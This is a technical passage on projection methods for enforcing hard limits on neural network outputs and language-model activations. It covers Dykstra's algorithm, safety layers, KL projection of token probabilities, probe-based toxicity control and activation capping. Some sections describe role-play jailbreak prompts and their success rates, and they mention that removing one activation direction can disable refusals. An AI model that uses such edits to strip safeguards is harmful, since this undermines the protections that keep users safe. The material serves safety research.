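| Round | Limit | Current point + stored correction | Projection | New stored correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ ≤ 0 | (2, 1) + (0, 0) = (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (2, 0) + (0, 0) = (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | x₂ ≤ 0 | (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

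In round 2, adding back (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which already satisfies x₂ ≤ 0, so the correction becomes zero. A third round leaves (0.5, −0.5) unchanged.

At the end of each row, the current point plus all stored corrections equals the starting point. After round 1, (1, −1) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). Each stored correction is a non-negative multiple of its limit's direction aᵢ, so the current point p always satisfies x − p = λ₁a₁ + … + λₘaₘ. It is the projection if it also satisfies all the limits and the corrections of inactive limits are zero. Boyle and Dykstra proved that the points converge to the projection. Since each correction is a multiple of a known direction, Vestini and Kempf store it as a single number, and a round takes about 4md operations.

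Reaching the answer in two rounds depended on the starting point. Bauschke and colleagues use the same two limits with starting points (s, s), where s is positive. From (1, 1), rounds of Dykstra's algorithm end at (½, −½), (¼, −¼) and so on, without ever reaching the projection (0, 0). In the earlier example with x₁ ≤ x₂, Dykstra's algorithm visits the same points as alternating projection, so every round ends slightly outside C. As Vestini and Kempf point out, no finite number of steps guarantees a point in C.

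The projection theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a program that stops early will return a point in C. One remedy is to project onto slightly tighter limits, replacing bᵢ with bᵢ − 0.01, and to stop once the point satisfies the original limits. In the example with x₁ ≤ x₂, this happens after eight rounds. The result lies in C but is no longer exactly the nearest point.

It is harder to predict how long the computation will take. For polytopes, the distance to the projection eventually shrinks at least geometrically, and *Convergence rate analysis of a Dykstra-type projection algorithm* (2023) starts from this result. For general convex sets, *The supporting halfspace- quadratic programming strategy* (2016) cites a slower rate, proportional to 1/k after k steps, which holds only under an extra condition. Even for polytopes, the bound contains a constant that depends on the starting point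 and that nobody can compute in advance.

The algorithm can also stall. Bauschke and colleagues analysed a line that crosses the square with corners (±1, ±1), and found starting points from which successive rounds return to the same corner while only the stored corrections change. Moving the starting point farther away can make the stall arbitrarily long. A program that stops when the point stops moving would return the corner, which isn't on the line, so it should test the optimality conditions instead. For polytopes, Vestini and Kempf derived a formula for the remaining length of a stall. In their example with the square and a line, their version of the algorithm detected the stall in the second round and skipped 14 rounds with one update. The formula holds for any number of dimensions and limits, but they tested their version only on this two-dimensional example.

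### When the limits contradict each other

Suppose a designer requires both x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 1. From (2, 1), alternating projection goes to (0, 1), then (1, 1), then back to (0, 1), and so on forever. These two points are as close together as any two points of the two half-spaces can be. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Censor and Zaknoon, 2018), a review, recounts Cheney and Goldstein's 1959 proof that any pair of points the method settles on is a closest pair. A program that stops after a fixed number of rounds returns a point that satisfies only the limit applied last.

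With three or more incompatible sets, at least one of them bounded, the points approach a cycle with one point in each set. Whether these cycles minimise anything, such as the total distance between successive points, was an open question for decades. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011), in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, proved that no single function has the cycles as its minimisers for every choice of sets. Stopping on such a cycle is therefore hard to defend as a compromise between the sets.

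Dykstra's algorithm fails differently. With the limits x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, its stored corrections grow by 1 in every round. But growing corrections alone don't prove that the limits contradict each other. In an example from Bauschke and colleagues, the limits x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 1 are compatible, but from −100 the algorithm alternates between 0 and 1 for 101 rounds before it settles at 1.

A designer can check once, before the model runs, whether the limits contradict each other. A linear program finds the smallest t for which some point satisfies aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ + t for all i, and C is empty exactly when that t is positive. Limits with linearly independent directions never contradict each other, whatever their thresholds, because some point satisfies aᵢ·y = bᵢ for all of them. With 20 limits and 4,096 coordinates, contradictions should therefore be rare unless two limits use opposite directions.

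Compatible limits can still require a very large correction. The limits x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ + 0.01x₂ ≥ 1 have independent directions, so C is not empty. The point (0, 0) satisfies the first limit and misses the second by 1, but the nearest point of C is (0, 100). Alternating projection would need about 7,000 rounds to cover half that distance.

### Slack variables

The usual remedy for both problems is to let the solver break a limit at a price. The program adds a slack variable sᵢ ≥ 0 to each limit and solves

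minimise ½‖y − x‖² + w(s₁ + … + sₘ) subject to aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ + sᵢ.

A solution always exists, because any point is allowed if the slacks are large enough. The weight w sets how heavily a violation is penalised. For the contradictory limits x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 1, any w above 1 moves (2, 1) to (1, 1), which satisfies the second limit and breaks the first by 1. Using the penalty (w/2)sᵢ² instead spreads the violation across both limits. With w = 100, the result is about (0.51, 1), which breaks each limit by about 0.5. Censor and Zaknoon describe a related least-squares compromise, which minimises a weighted sum of squared distances to all the sets.

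With slack, the result is no longer guaranteed to lie in C, even when the limits are compatible. For the single limit x₁ ≤ 3 with squared slack, a first coordinate of 5 moves to 3.2 when w = 9 and to 3.02 when w = 99, and no finite weight brings it to 3. Linear slack is the finite penalty mentioned earlier among Moreau's proximity operators, with w as the penalty per unit of violation. It gives the exact projection whenever w is at least as large as every λᵢ in the optimality conditions. But the λᵢ grow as the activation moves away from C, so if a prompt pushes the activation far enough outside C, the result can still violate the limit.

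Censor and Zaknoon also review work by Combettes and Bondon that divides the limits into hard and soft. The solution must satisfy the hard limits exactly and, subject to that, violate the soft ones as little as possible. A designer could treat a limit on dangerous instructions as hard and a limit on rudeness as soft. The solution is then guaranteed to satisfy only the hard limits, and only if they are compatible with each other and the solver meets them exactly.

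## Projecting outputs: actions and probabilities

The guarantee is strongest when the projection acts on the output itself, because no later layer can undo the correction. A designer can also state the limit directly, since the numbers in a robot's command or a list of token probabilities have known meanings.

### A safety layer for a robot's actions

Chen and colleagues built on *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). Its goal was a program that controls robots and industrial equipment without breaking any limits, even while it is still learning by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state s, and its policy (the network that chooses actions) proposes an action u, such as a vector of velocities or forces. Each limit is a ceiling b on a measured quantity such as a temperature.

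Nobody has written down how the action changes that quantity, so Dalal and colleagues approximate the effect as linear:

next value ≈ current value + g(s)·u.

A small neural network, which they train beforehand on logs of random actions, computes the vector g(s) from the state. Under this approximation the permitted actions form a half-space, and the formula for a half-space gives the corrected action

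u − λg(s), with λ = max(0, current value + g(s)·u − b) / ‖g(s)‖².

Suppose a room is at 24 degrees, the temperature limit is 25, and g(s) = (1, 2) for two heaters. The policy outputs (1, 1), which would bring the room to 27 degrees. The excess is 2 and ‖g(s)‖² is 5, so λ = 0.4. The corrected action is (0.6, 0.2), with a predicted temperature of 25.

With several limits, the safety layer computes λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one limit is active at the solution, which is plausible for a robot that is near one wall at a time. That assumption doesn't guarantee that the formula gives the right answer. For example, with the limits u₂ ≤ 0 and 10u₁ + 10u₂ ≤ 0 and the action (2, 1), the nearest permitted action is (0.5, −0.5), where only the limit on the sum is active. But λ is 1 for the limit on u₂ and 0.15 for the limit on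 the sum, so the layer returns (2, 0), which breaks the limit on the sum. Writing that limit as u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0 would raise its λ to 1.5 and give the right answer. The problem can't arise if the original action breaks only one limit.

The tests used four simulated tasks. In two, the program set a ball's velocity to move it towards a changing target, in one or three dimensions. In the other two, it controlled a spaceship's thrust to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ended when the ball left its region or the spaceship touched a wall. Over ten training runs per task, the program with the safety layer never broke a limit. Without the layer, the same learning algorithm broke limits in many episodes, and so did a version with penalties for approaching the walls, at every margin that Dalal and colleagues tried. Only the version with the safety layer learned the spaceship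 tasks.

The absence of violations is an experimental result, since the projection theorem guarantees only that the predicted value stays below the ceiling. The real value can exceed it if g(s) is wrong or if a fast spaceship can't stop in time. Dalal and colleagues therefore left a margin. In the ball tasks, the layer began correcting 0.1 from the edge of a region of width 1. They also restrict the method to systems in which one or a few steps are enough to avoid a violation. In other systems, a permitted action may lead to a state from which every action breaks a limit, so the process lacks forward invariance. When each episode of the training data repeated a single random action, g(s) predicted more accurately, but the safety layer performed worse.

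### Training through a projection

A developer can add a projection to a trained network or include it during training. Training changes each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Computing the gradient requires the derivative of every step between the weight and the loss, including the projection.

For a polytope, the optimality conditions supply this derivative. Let the rows of the matrix A be the directions of the active limits, which must be linearly independent, and let Aᵀ be A with rows and columns exchanged. The projection p of x satisfies

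x − p = Aᵀλ and Ap = b.

If x changes by a small amount dx and the same limits stay active, then dx − dp = Aᵀdλ and A dp = 0. Solving these equations gives

dp = (I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A) dx.

The matrix in brackets removes the part of dx perpendicular to the active edges and keeps the part parallel to them. For the limit x₁ ≤ 3, it sets the first coordinate of dx to zero.

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, used the same approach for general quadratic programs. All the coefficients of an OptNet layer's program may depend on the previous layer, so training can adjust the limits as well as the point that the layer corrects. Amos and Kolter report that computing the gradient takes almost no extra computation once the solver has found the solution. A network with an OptNet layer learned to play 4×4 Sudoku from unsolved and solved puzzles, without being given the rules. *Learning to Sequence and Blend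 Robot Skills via Differentiable Optimization* (2022) uses an OptNet layer to learn how important each of a robot's skills is during a task. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019) extended the technique to a much larger class of convex problems and removed the need for users to rewrite each problem in a rigid standard form.

The derivative also shows why training through a projection can stall. Suppose the network proposes (5, 1), the limit is x₁ ≤ 3 and the best output would be (2, 1). The projection returns (3, 1), so lowering the first coordinate of the output would reduce the loss. But lowering the proposal from 5 to 4.9 still gives 3, so the gradient for that coordinate is zero and training on this example does not push the proposal lower. At a corner where as many independent limits are active as there are coordinates, the whole gradient is zero.

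One remedy is to add the penalty ½‖x − Px‖² to the loss. Its gradient is x − Px, here (2, 0), which points in the direction that the projection removed. The penalty pulls the proposal back towards 3, and the ordinary gradient works again once the proposal is inside C.

### Other layers for hard limits

Several newer layers enforce limits without solving a full quadratic program for every output. They differ in which limits they can enforce and in how they move an output that violates a limit.

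*DC3* (2021) accepts nonlinear as well as linear limits. The network outputs only some of the variables, and a completion step computes the rest from the equality constraints. A correction step then reduces violations of the inequalities by gradient descent. It subtracts γ times the gradient of the squared violation, in the form given by *SOMTP* (2024), a paper on planning robot trajectories. If the limit is x₁ ≤ 3, the first coordinate starts at 5 and γ = 0.1, each step reduces the excess by a fifth, from 2 to 1.6 and then to 1.28. The excess is about 0.21 after ten steps and never reaches zero.

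In *RAYEN*, Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023) choose a point z in the interior of C before training. The network outputs a step v, and the layer moves from z along v until it completes the step or reaches the edge of C. In the triangle from the earlier examples, with z = (1, 1) and v = (5, 0), the full step would end at (6, 1), but the layer stops at (3, 1). The Euclidean projection of (6, 1) is the corner (4, 0). RAYEN computes the distance to the edge directly, without repeated corrections, and the output lies in C for every input and every setting of the weights. Tordesillas and colleagues report that imposing 1,000 quadratic limits on 1,000 variables adds 8 milliseconds.

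RAYEN is fast, but it requires the set C to be the same for all inputs, and its map can enlarge distances. With z = (0, 0) and the limit x₂ ≤ 1, the points (10, 2) and (10, 1.9) are 0.1 apart, but the layer sends them to (5, 1) and about (5.26, 1), which are about 0.26 apart. Gradients can also vanish, because lengthening v has no effect once the output is on the edge of C. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) lists RAYEN's gradients as clipped or flat, and proposes a layer whose outputs always lie strictly inside the set.

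*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) enforces linear limits that change with the input. It solves one system of linear equations to move the output to the edge of every broken limit while leaving the value aᵢ·x unchanged for every satisfied one. For the point (2, 1) and the limits x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂, this gives the nearest allowed point, (0, 0), in one step, whereas alternating projection only approaches it. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 replaces x₁ ≤ x₂, the method still returns (0, 0), although (0.5, −0.5) is nearer.

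HardNet needs linearly independent directions, so it can't enforce all three sides of the triangle. *CAffNet* (2026) removes this restriction by splitting the limits into smaller groups and choosing the closest candidate projection. Its guarantee covers any number of linear limits, provided some output satisfies them all. Both papers also prove that a network with the layer can still approximate, as closely as desired, functions that obey the limits.

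In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) compute the Euclidean projection itself. They write C as the intersection of the solutions to a system of linear equations and a simpler set, such as a box, adding extra variables where necessary. They then apply the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, another method based on repeated projection, which handles the two sets in turn. After finitely many steps, the output satisfies the equations exactly but the inequalities only approximately. To obtain the gradient, they differentiate the condition that one more step would leave the limit of the iteration unchanged, instead of differentiating every step, and solve the resulting linear system approximately.

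| Design | Permitted limits | Limits may vary with the input | Is the result the nearest point? | Is the result in C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | linear and nonlinear | yes | no | approximately, if the correction converges |
| RAYEN | linear and several other convex types | no | no | always |
| HardNet, linear version | linear, with independent directions | yes | not in general | always |
| CAffNet | linear, any number | yes | it picks the nearest candidate | always, if the limits are compatible |
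| Πnet | convex sets built from simple parts | yes | approximately | equalities exactly, inequalities approximately |

In one of Min and Azizan's tests, the networks had to fit a function between −2 and 2 while avoiding forbidden regions, with 50 training examples, all between −1.2 and 1.2. The largest violation averaged 3.16 for an ordinary network, 3.70 for one trained with a penalty and 2.31 for DC3. HardNet had no violations and ran in 0.88 milliseconds, compared with 6.02 for DC3. On an optimisation problem with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, violations were zero to one decimal place for both DC3 and HardNet, but HardNet came closer to the best objective value.

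Grontas and colleagues tested larger problems of this kind, with 1,000 variables and 500 constraints of each type. DC3 failed to train with its default settings. They retuned it, but judged its constraint violations too large for any meaningful application. Πnet's violations stayed below their threshold of 0.001. Πnet took 0.28 seconds for 1,024 problems, compared with 0.025 seconds for DC3, 19 seconds for a general-purpose differentiable solver and about three hours for a conventional solver. Each of the two sets of results comes from the designers of the method that did best in it.

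### A cap on the expected harm of the next token

A next-token distribution p is a point of the probability simplex, usually with tens of thousands of coordinates. Suppose each token i has a cost cᵢ that measures the harm it would do in the current context. A designer can then cap the expected cost:

p₁c₁ + … + pₙcₙ ≤ b.

This is a half-space with direction c, so the permitted distributions form a closed convex set, which is nonempty as long as b is at least the lowest cost. The limit is exactly linear, unlike the approximate temperature model in the safety layer. A classifier usually has to supply the costs, and whether a word is harmful may depend on its context.

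Euclidean distance is a poor fit for probabilities. It treats a rise from 0 to 0.1 like a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, although the rise from 0 makes the model write something that it would never have written. The usual alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from the model's own distribution q,

D(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ).

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to a token that has zero probability under q. It isn't a distance in the usual sense, because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ. The permitted distribution p with the smallest D(p‖q) is the information projection of q.

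To find it, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the cap and another, ν, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1 + λcᵢ + ν = 0,

and therefore

pᵢ = qᵢe^(−λcᵢ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of qᵢe^(−λcᵢ) over all tokens. If q already satisfies the cap, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, for any b above the lowest cost, λ is the number at which the expected cost equals b. The expected cost falls as λ rises, so a program can find λ by repeatedly halving an interval. In a language model, the whole correction consists of subtracting λcᵢ from each token's score before the softmax.

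Suppose the text so far is "You are" and the model considers three next tokens, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and penalties 0, 1 and 3. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cap of 0.6.

| Token | Cost | Model's probability | Factor e^(−λc) | Product | KL projection | Euclidean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
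| "silly" | 1 | 0.30 | 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| "stupid" | 3 | 0.40 | 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Here λ = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The products sum to 0.5, and dividing each by that total gives the KL projection. Its expected cost is 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.6, as required. With a cap of 0.3, the Euclidean projection would reduce the probability of "stupid" to zero, while the KL projection would reduce it to about 0.03.

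The cap limits an average, so a program that samples from the KL projection in the table still writes "stupid" one time in ten. A designer who wants to exclude the word has to set its probability to zero and rescale the others. This is also an information projection, onto the set of distributions that give "stupid" zero probability.

Euclidean projection moves a point closer to every point of C, and information projection has the same property. If the original distribution q breaks the cap, then for every permitted distribution r,

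D(r‖q) = D(r‖p) + D(p‖q) + λ(b − r·c).

The last term can't be negative, so D(r‖p) is smaller than D(r‖q) by at least D(p‖q). It also follows from the identity that D(r‖q) is at least as large as D(p‖q) for every permitted r, so p is the solution.

### From one token to a whole answer

Capping each token's expected harm doesn't cap the harm of a whole answer, because small harms add up. If every token independently has a 1% chance of being an insult, a 500-token answer contains at least one insult with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. Dividing the permitted total by 500 would limit the expected sum, but the resulting cap would be too strict for any token that requires more than an equal share.

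For robots, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) limits the total cost of an episode instead of the cost of each step. The program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. If the sum reaches the limit, the program switches to a fallback policy it had from the start. Under the paper's assumptions, the safety constraint holds in every episode with high probability. A language model would need a comparable estimate of the harm that the rest of a half-written answer will do.

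Tokens may also be harmful only in combination. Every sentence of a poison recipe can be ordinary on its own, and a classifier that scores one token at a time may raise its harm scores only near the end, when the user already has most of the recipe.

Correcting one token at a time also distorts the choice among acceptable answers. Suppose a model starts its answer with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and continues harmfully 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. If a program removes only the harmful continuations, half of the answers still start with A, but only 10% of the original model's harmless answers do. A distribution over whole answers that keeps this 10% share is also closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.69, compared with 1.20 for the token-by-token correction.

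Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, project the distribution over whole texts. They fix the expected value of a feature φ(x) of the text x, requiring for example that half of all texts mention a woman or that every text is about sport. The distributions that meet such requirements again form a convex set. If a(x) is the original model's probability for the text x, the projection typically has the form

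p(x) proportional to a(x)e^(λφ(x)),

where λ may now be positive or negative, since the requirement is an equality. For a rule that every text must obey, the projection gives disobedient texts probability zero and rescales the rest, as in the example with A and B. To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues draw texts from the original model, weight each by e^(λφ(x)), and adjust λ until the weighted average of φ is close to the target.

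The formula specifies how much more probable one text should be than another, but it doesn't give a quick way to generate texts with those probabilities, because the probability of a token now depends on every possible way of finishing the text. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) treats sampling from such distributions as a challenging problem. Khalifa and colleagues instead train a second language model to imitate p. They draw texts from the best approximation so far, give more weight to texts that this approximation produces too rarely, and train the second model to make the heavily weighted texts more likely.

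Although the projection p meets the requirements, the trained model that writes the text falls short of them. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues started with a version of the language model GPT-2 that wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, of which 7.4% were about women. The target was 50%, and the trained model reached about 36%. When they required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

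The texts did stay varied. A competing method, which maximised a reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, often met a requirement more fully but wrote less diverse text. When the requirement was a very positive tone, 4,418 of its 10,000 samples contained the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.

If every answer must obey a rule, a program can sample from p exactly by generating complete answers and discarding those that a classifier judges to break the rule. If a share Z of the model's answers pass, this takes 1/Z attempts on average, so Z = 0.99 adds almost no computation. But one of Khalifa and colleagues' rules required the text to contain the word "amusing", which GPT-2 used in about 6 of every 100,000 texts, so each success would take roughly 17,000 attempts. An adversarial prompt that makes most of a model's answers harmful also lowers Z, and the program then needs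 many more attempts or has to refuse.

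## One linear limit inside a language model

The coordinates of an activation have no known meaning, so a designer can't set a limit on them as directly as on a heater or a token probability. *LiSeCo* (Linear Semantic Control; Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) gets around this with a linear probe. It converts a requirement such as "the probe's toxicity probability is at most 10%" into a half-space, then projects activations onto that half-space as the model generates text.

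### From a probability to a half-space

The probe has two weight vectors, w₁ for non-toxic text and w₂ for toxic text. It computes the scores w₁·x and w₂·x for an activation x and applies the softmax function, so the probability of toxicity is

e^(w₂·x) / (e^(w₁·x) + e^(w₂·x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(w·x)), with w = w₁ − w₂.

This is at most p exactly when 1 + e^(w·x) ≥ 1/p, which rearranges to

w·x ≥ log(1/p − 1).

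That is a half-space with direction −w and threshold −log(1/p − 1). The projection formula for a half-space then gives

Px = x + max(0, log(1/p − 1) − w·x) w / ‖w‖².

Cheng and Amo Alonso obtain the same correction by minimising its squared length subject to the limit.

With p = 0.1, w = (3, 4) and x = (0.1, 0.1), w·x is 0.7, so the probe gives a toxicity probability of 1/(1 + e^0.7) ≈ 0.33. The limit requires w·x ≥ log 9 ≈ 2.20, so x falls short by about 1.50. Dividing this shortfall by ‖w‖² = 25 gives 0.060, so the correction is 0.060 × (3, 4) ≈ (0.18, 0.24). The corrected activation is about (0.28, 0.34), where the probe gives exactly 0.1.

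A stricter limit requires a longer correction, but the length grows slowly, from about 0.30 for p = 0.1 to 0.78 for p = 0.01 and 1.24 for p = 0.001.

The latest version of the method also allows a lower bound, for example to keep the sentiment of a text between two scores. The safe set is then the slab between two parallel edges. An activation can't be on the wrong side of both edges, so applying the half-space formula once still gives the exact projection. The paper's theorem applies the function that turns scores into probabilities to the two bounds, but the proof shows that it should apply the inverse of that function. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that the same formula could be used to make text more toxic.

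### One layer at a time

Each layer has its own probe, and therefore its own half-space. The program corrects the activation after one layer, passes it to the next layer, and corrects the result there if necessary.

Correcting each layer's output separately does not minimise the total correction. Suppose an activation is a single number x, the limit is x ≤ 3 after each of two layers, and the second layer doubles its input. If the first layer outputs 3, the program makes no correction, the second layer outputs 6, and the program subtracts 3. The squared corrections sum to 9. Subtracting 1.2 after the first layer would give 1.8, which the second layer would double to 3.6, leaving 0.6 to subtract. The squared corrections would then sum to 1.8.

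Finding the best combination was easy here because the second layer only doubled its input. Real layers are nonlinear, so the set of early activations that satisfy a later limit need not be convex. Choosing all the corrections jointly would have no closed-form solution and might require running the layers many times for each token. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore solve a separate problem at each layer, and each of these problems has an exact solution. Each correction is the smallest possible for the activation that reaches that layer.

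The paper also proves that limiting the activations would limit the toxicity of the text if, for every possible activation, the probe's value equalled the toxicity score of the output that the remaining layers produce. The paper calls this assumption strict. A trained probe only has to classify most of its examples correctly.

### Toxicity, naturalness and delay

An earlier version of the paper tested the method on three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B). Cheng and her co-authors trained the probes on online comments with toxicity labels. They then had the models continue prompts from a separate collection and scored the continuations with an external toxicity classifier. People who did not know which method had produced each continuation also rated its naturalness from 1 to 5.

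| Model | Average probe accuracy | Correlation of probe with external classifier | Seconds per token, without and with LiSeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 87.2% | 0.20 | 0.113, 0.132 |
| Mistral | 86.0% | 0.38 | 0.157, 0.169 |
| Pythia | 89.6% | 0.06 | 0.095, 0.109 |

The main comparison used 25 prompts for Llama and 37 for each of the other models, all of which had led the unmodified model to produce toxic text. The corrected probe scores stayed below p, as the formula requires. The external classifier also labelled fewer texts toxic as p decreased. With p = 0.01, Llama did about as well as a version its developer had trained to follow instructions. But the share of texts that the classifier labelled toxic exceeded p for Llama and Pythia, and stayed at or below p only for Mistral.

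A possible reason is that Pythia's probe scores barely correlated with the external classifier's scores on text that the model wrote (see the table), even though the probes had the highest accuracy on labelled comments.

Mistral's low toxicity rate may also be due to a loss of readable text. Naturalness fell as p fell, most visibly in Mistral, and the paper's sample text from Mistral at p = 0.01 soon turns into a long row of quotation marks, which a toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag. One sample isn't enough to tell how often this happened, but a low toxicity rate is useful only if the text is still readable.

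LiSeCo made generation 8% to 17% slower. The half-space formula takes very little computation. Cheng and her co-authors attribute the delay to checking at every layer whether a correction is needed. Better software could probably reduce the delay.

The latest version adds tests on sentiment and on the choice between English and Spanish. In those tests too, the measured property of the text rises and falls with the threshold but does not match it. Cheng and Amo Alonso expect the method to be better at preventing unwanted text than at recovering from it.

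### Activation capping

A designer can limit how far a model strays from its usual character instead of limiting its toxicity. Developers train a chat model to answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can ask it to play someone else, such as a hacker who would comply with harmful requests. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction among the activations that measures this change in character.

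They listed 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle, and wrote five instructions for each. They asked the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the responses in which the model played it. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is the model's average activation in its default character minus the average over the roles that it fully adopted. If v is this direction and h is an activation, a high value of v·h means that h is close to the default character. The experiments used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

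The value can fall without an attack. In simulated conversations, it stayed within the assistant's range when users asked for help with coding or writing, but dropped in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

Activation capping replaces h with

h − v min(v·h − τ, 0),

where τ is a threshold. If v·h is at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the program adds (τ − v·h)v. The Euclidean projection onto the half-space v·y ≥ τ is

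h + max(0, τ − v·h) v / ‖v‖².

The two formulas agree for every h exactly when v has length one. If v = (2, 0), τ = 2 and h = (0, 5), the capping formula gives (4, 5), but the nearest point in the half-space is (1, 5). If v = (0.5, 0), with the same τ and h, capping gives (1, 5), which is still outside the half-space because its dot product with v is only 0.5. When v is a difference between two averages, it rarely has length one, so a program should divide it by its length before applying the formula and measure τ along the rescaled direction.

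To choose τ, Lu and colleagues computed v·h for 912,000 responses from the role experiments. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and performance. The best settings corrected layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Correcting only one layer was not enough for a useful effect.

The safety test combined role instructions with harmful questions in 1,100 prompts covering 44 categories of harm. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the prompts, a share called the attack success rate (ASR). When the same kinds of question came without a role instruction, the models gave harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

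Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, reports a reduction of roughly 50%. A 60% reduction from the starting rates above would leave an ASR between 26% and 35%, so capping makes these attacks succeed less often but doesn't stop them.

Lu and colleagues found no loss of performance on four capability tests:

| Test | Ability | Problems |
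|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | general knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | emotional intelligence | 171 |

Some settings slightly improved the scores. But Lu and colleagues used these results to select the threshold and layers, so the chosen setting may do somewhat worse on new prompts. They also tested it by replaying a few long conversations. In one, the uncapped Llama's reply had endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model's reply acknowledged signs of serious distress.

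Capping may often correct ordinary responses, although Anthropic describes it as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour unchanged. The threshold is the 25th percentile, which according to Lu and colleagues is close to the average value for the default assistant. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the threshold, and the program corrects them. The capability scores suggest that these corrections do little damage.

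One direction also misses some important differences. Instructions to play an angel and a demon moved the model a similar distance from its default character, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Across roles, position on the axis correlated moderately with later harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

The meaning of the axis may also depend on who wrote the token. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a small experiment that capped Qwen 3 32B only while the model was writing. The model's activations stayed near the assistant end during its own turns. At the user's tokens, the values along the axis hardly depended on the model's character, and the paper suggests that the axis represents the user there. Lu and colleagues applied the limit at every token, so they may also have changed how the model represented the user.

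Lu and colleagues say that bringing such interventions into production remains an open challenge. They tested no frontier models and ran every model without step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's account offers a public research demonstration where people can chat with a capped and an uncapped model.

### Removing a direction altogether

A designer might want an activation to carry no information about a concept, instead of just keeping the concept's value below a threshold. For a direction v of length one, replacing h with h − (v·h)v sets v·h to zero. This projects h onto the subspace of all vectors perpendicular to v. Such edits can also remove safeguards. Lu and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others, who influenced whether models refuse requests by removing a single direction.

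After one probe's direction is removed, another probe may still find the concept in other directions. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for ruling this out for linear classifiers. Suppose each activation belongs to a class, such as toxic or non-toxic. The activations linearly guard the class if, for any convex loss function, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. This holds exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

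That equal means are enough follows from Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. By this inequality, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at the average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so if the classes share a mean, their average predictions are equal. Always predicting that common value therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, logistic regression can lower its loss by giving a small weight to the difference between them.

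A map therefore only has to make the class means equal to erase a concept. Suppose the non-toxic activations are (−1, −2) and (−1, 0) and the toxic ones are (1, 0) and (1, 2). Their means are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). An orthogonal projection that removes the component along the difference between these means sends one activation from each class to (0.5, −0.5) and the other to (−0.5, 0.5). The means are now equal, and the average squared change is 2.5.

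LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, makes a smaller change. For two classes with mean difference δ, overall mean m and covariance matrix Σ (assumed invertible), it computes

r(x) = x − δ (δ·Σ⁻¹(x − m)) / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ).

In the example this simplifies to (0, x₂ − x₁). In each class, one activation moves to (0, −1) and the other to (0, 1), and the average squared change is 2. No other map made of a matrix and a constant shift equalises the class means with a smaller average squared change. The same map is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product.

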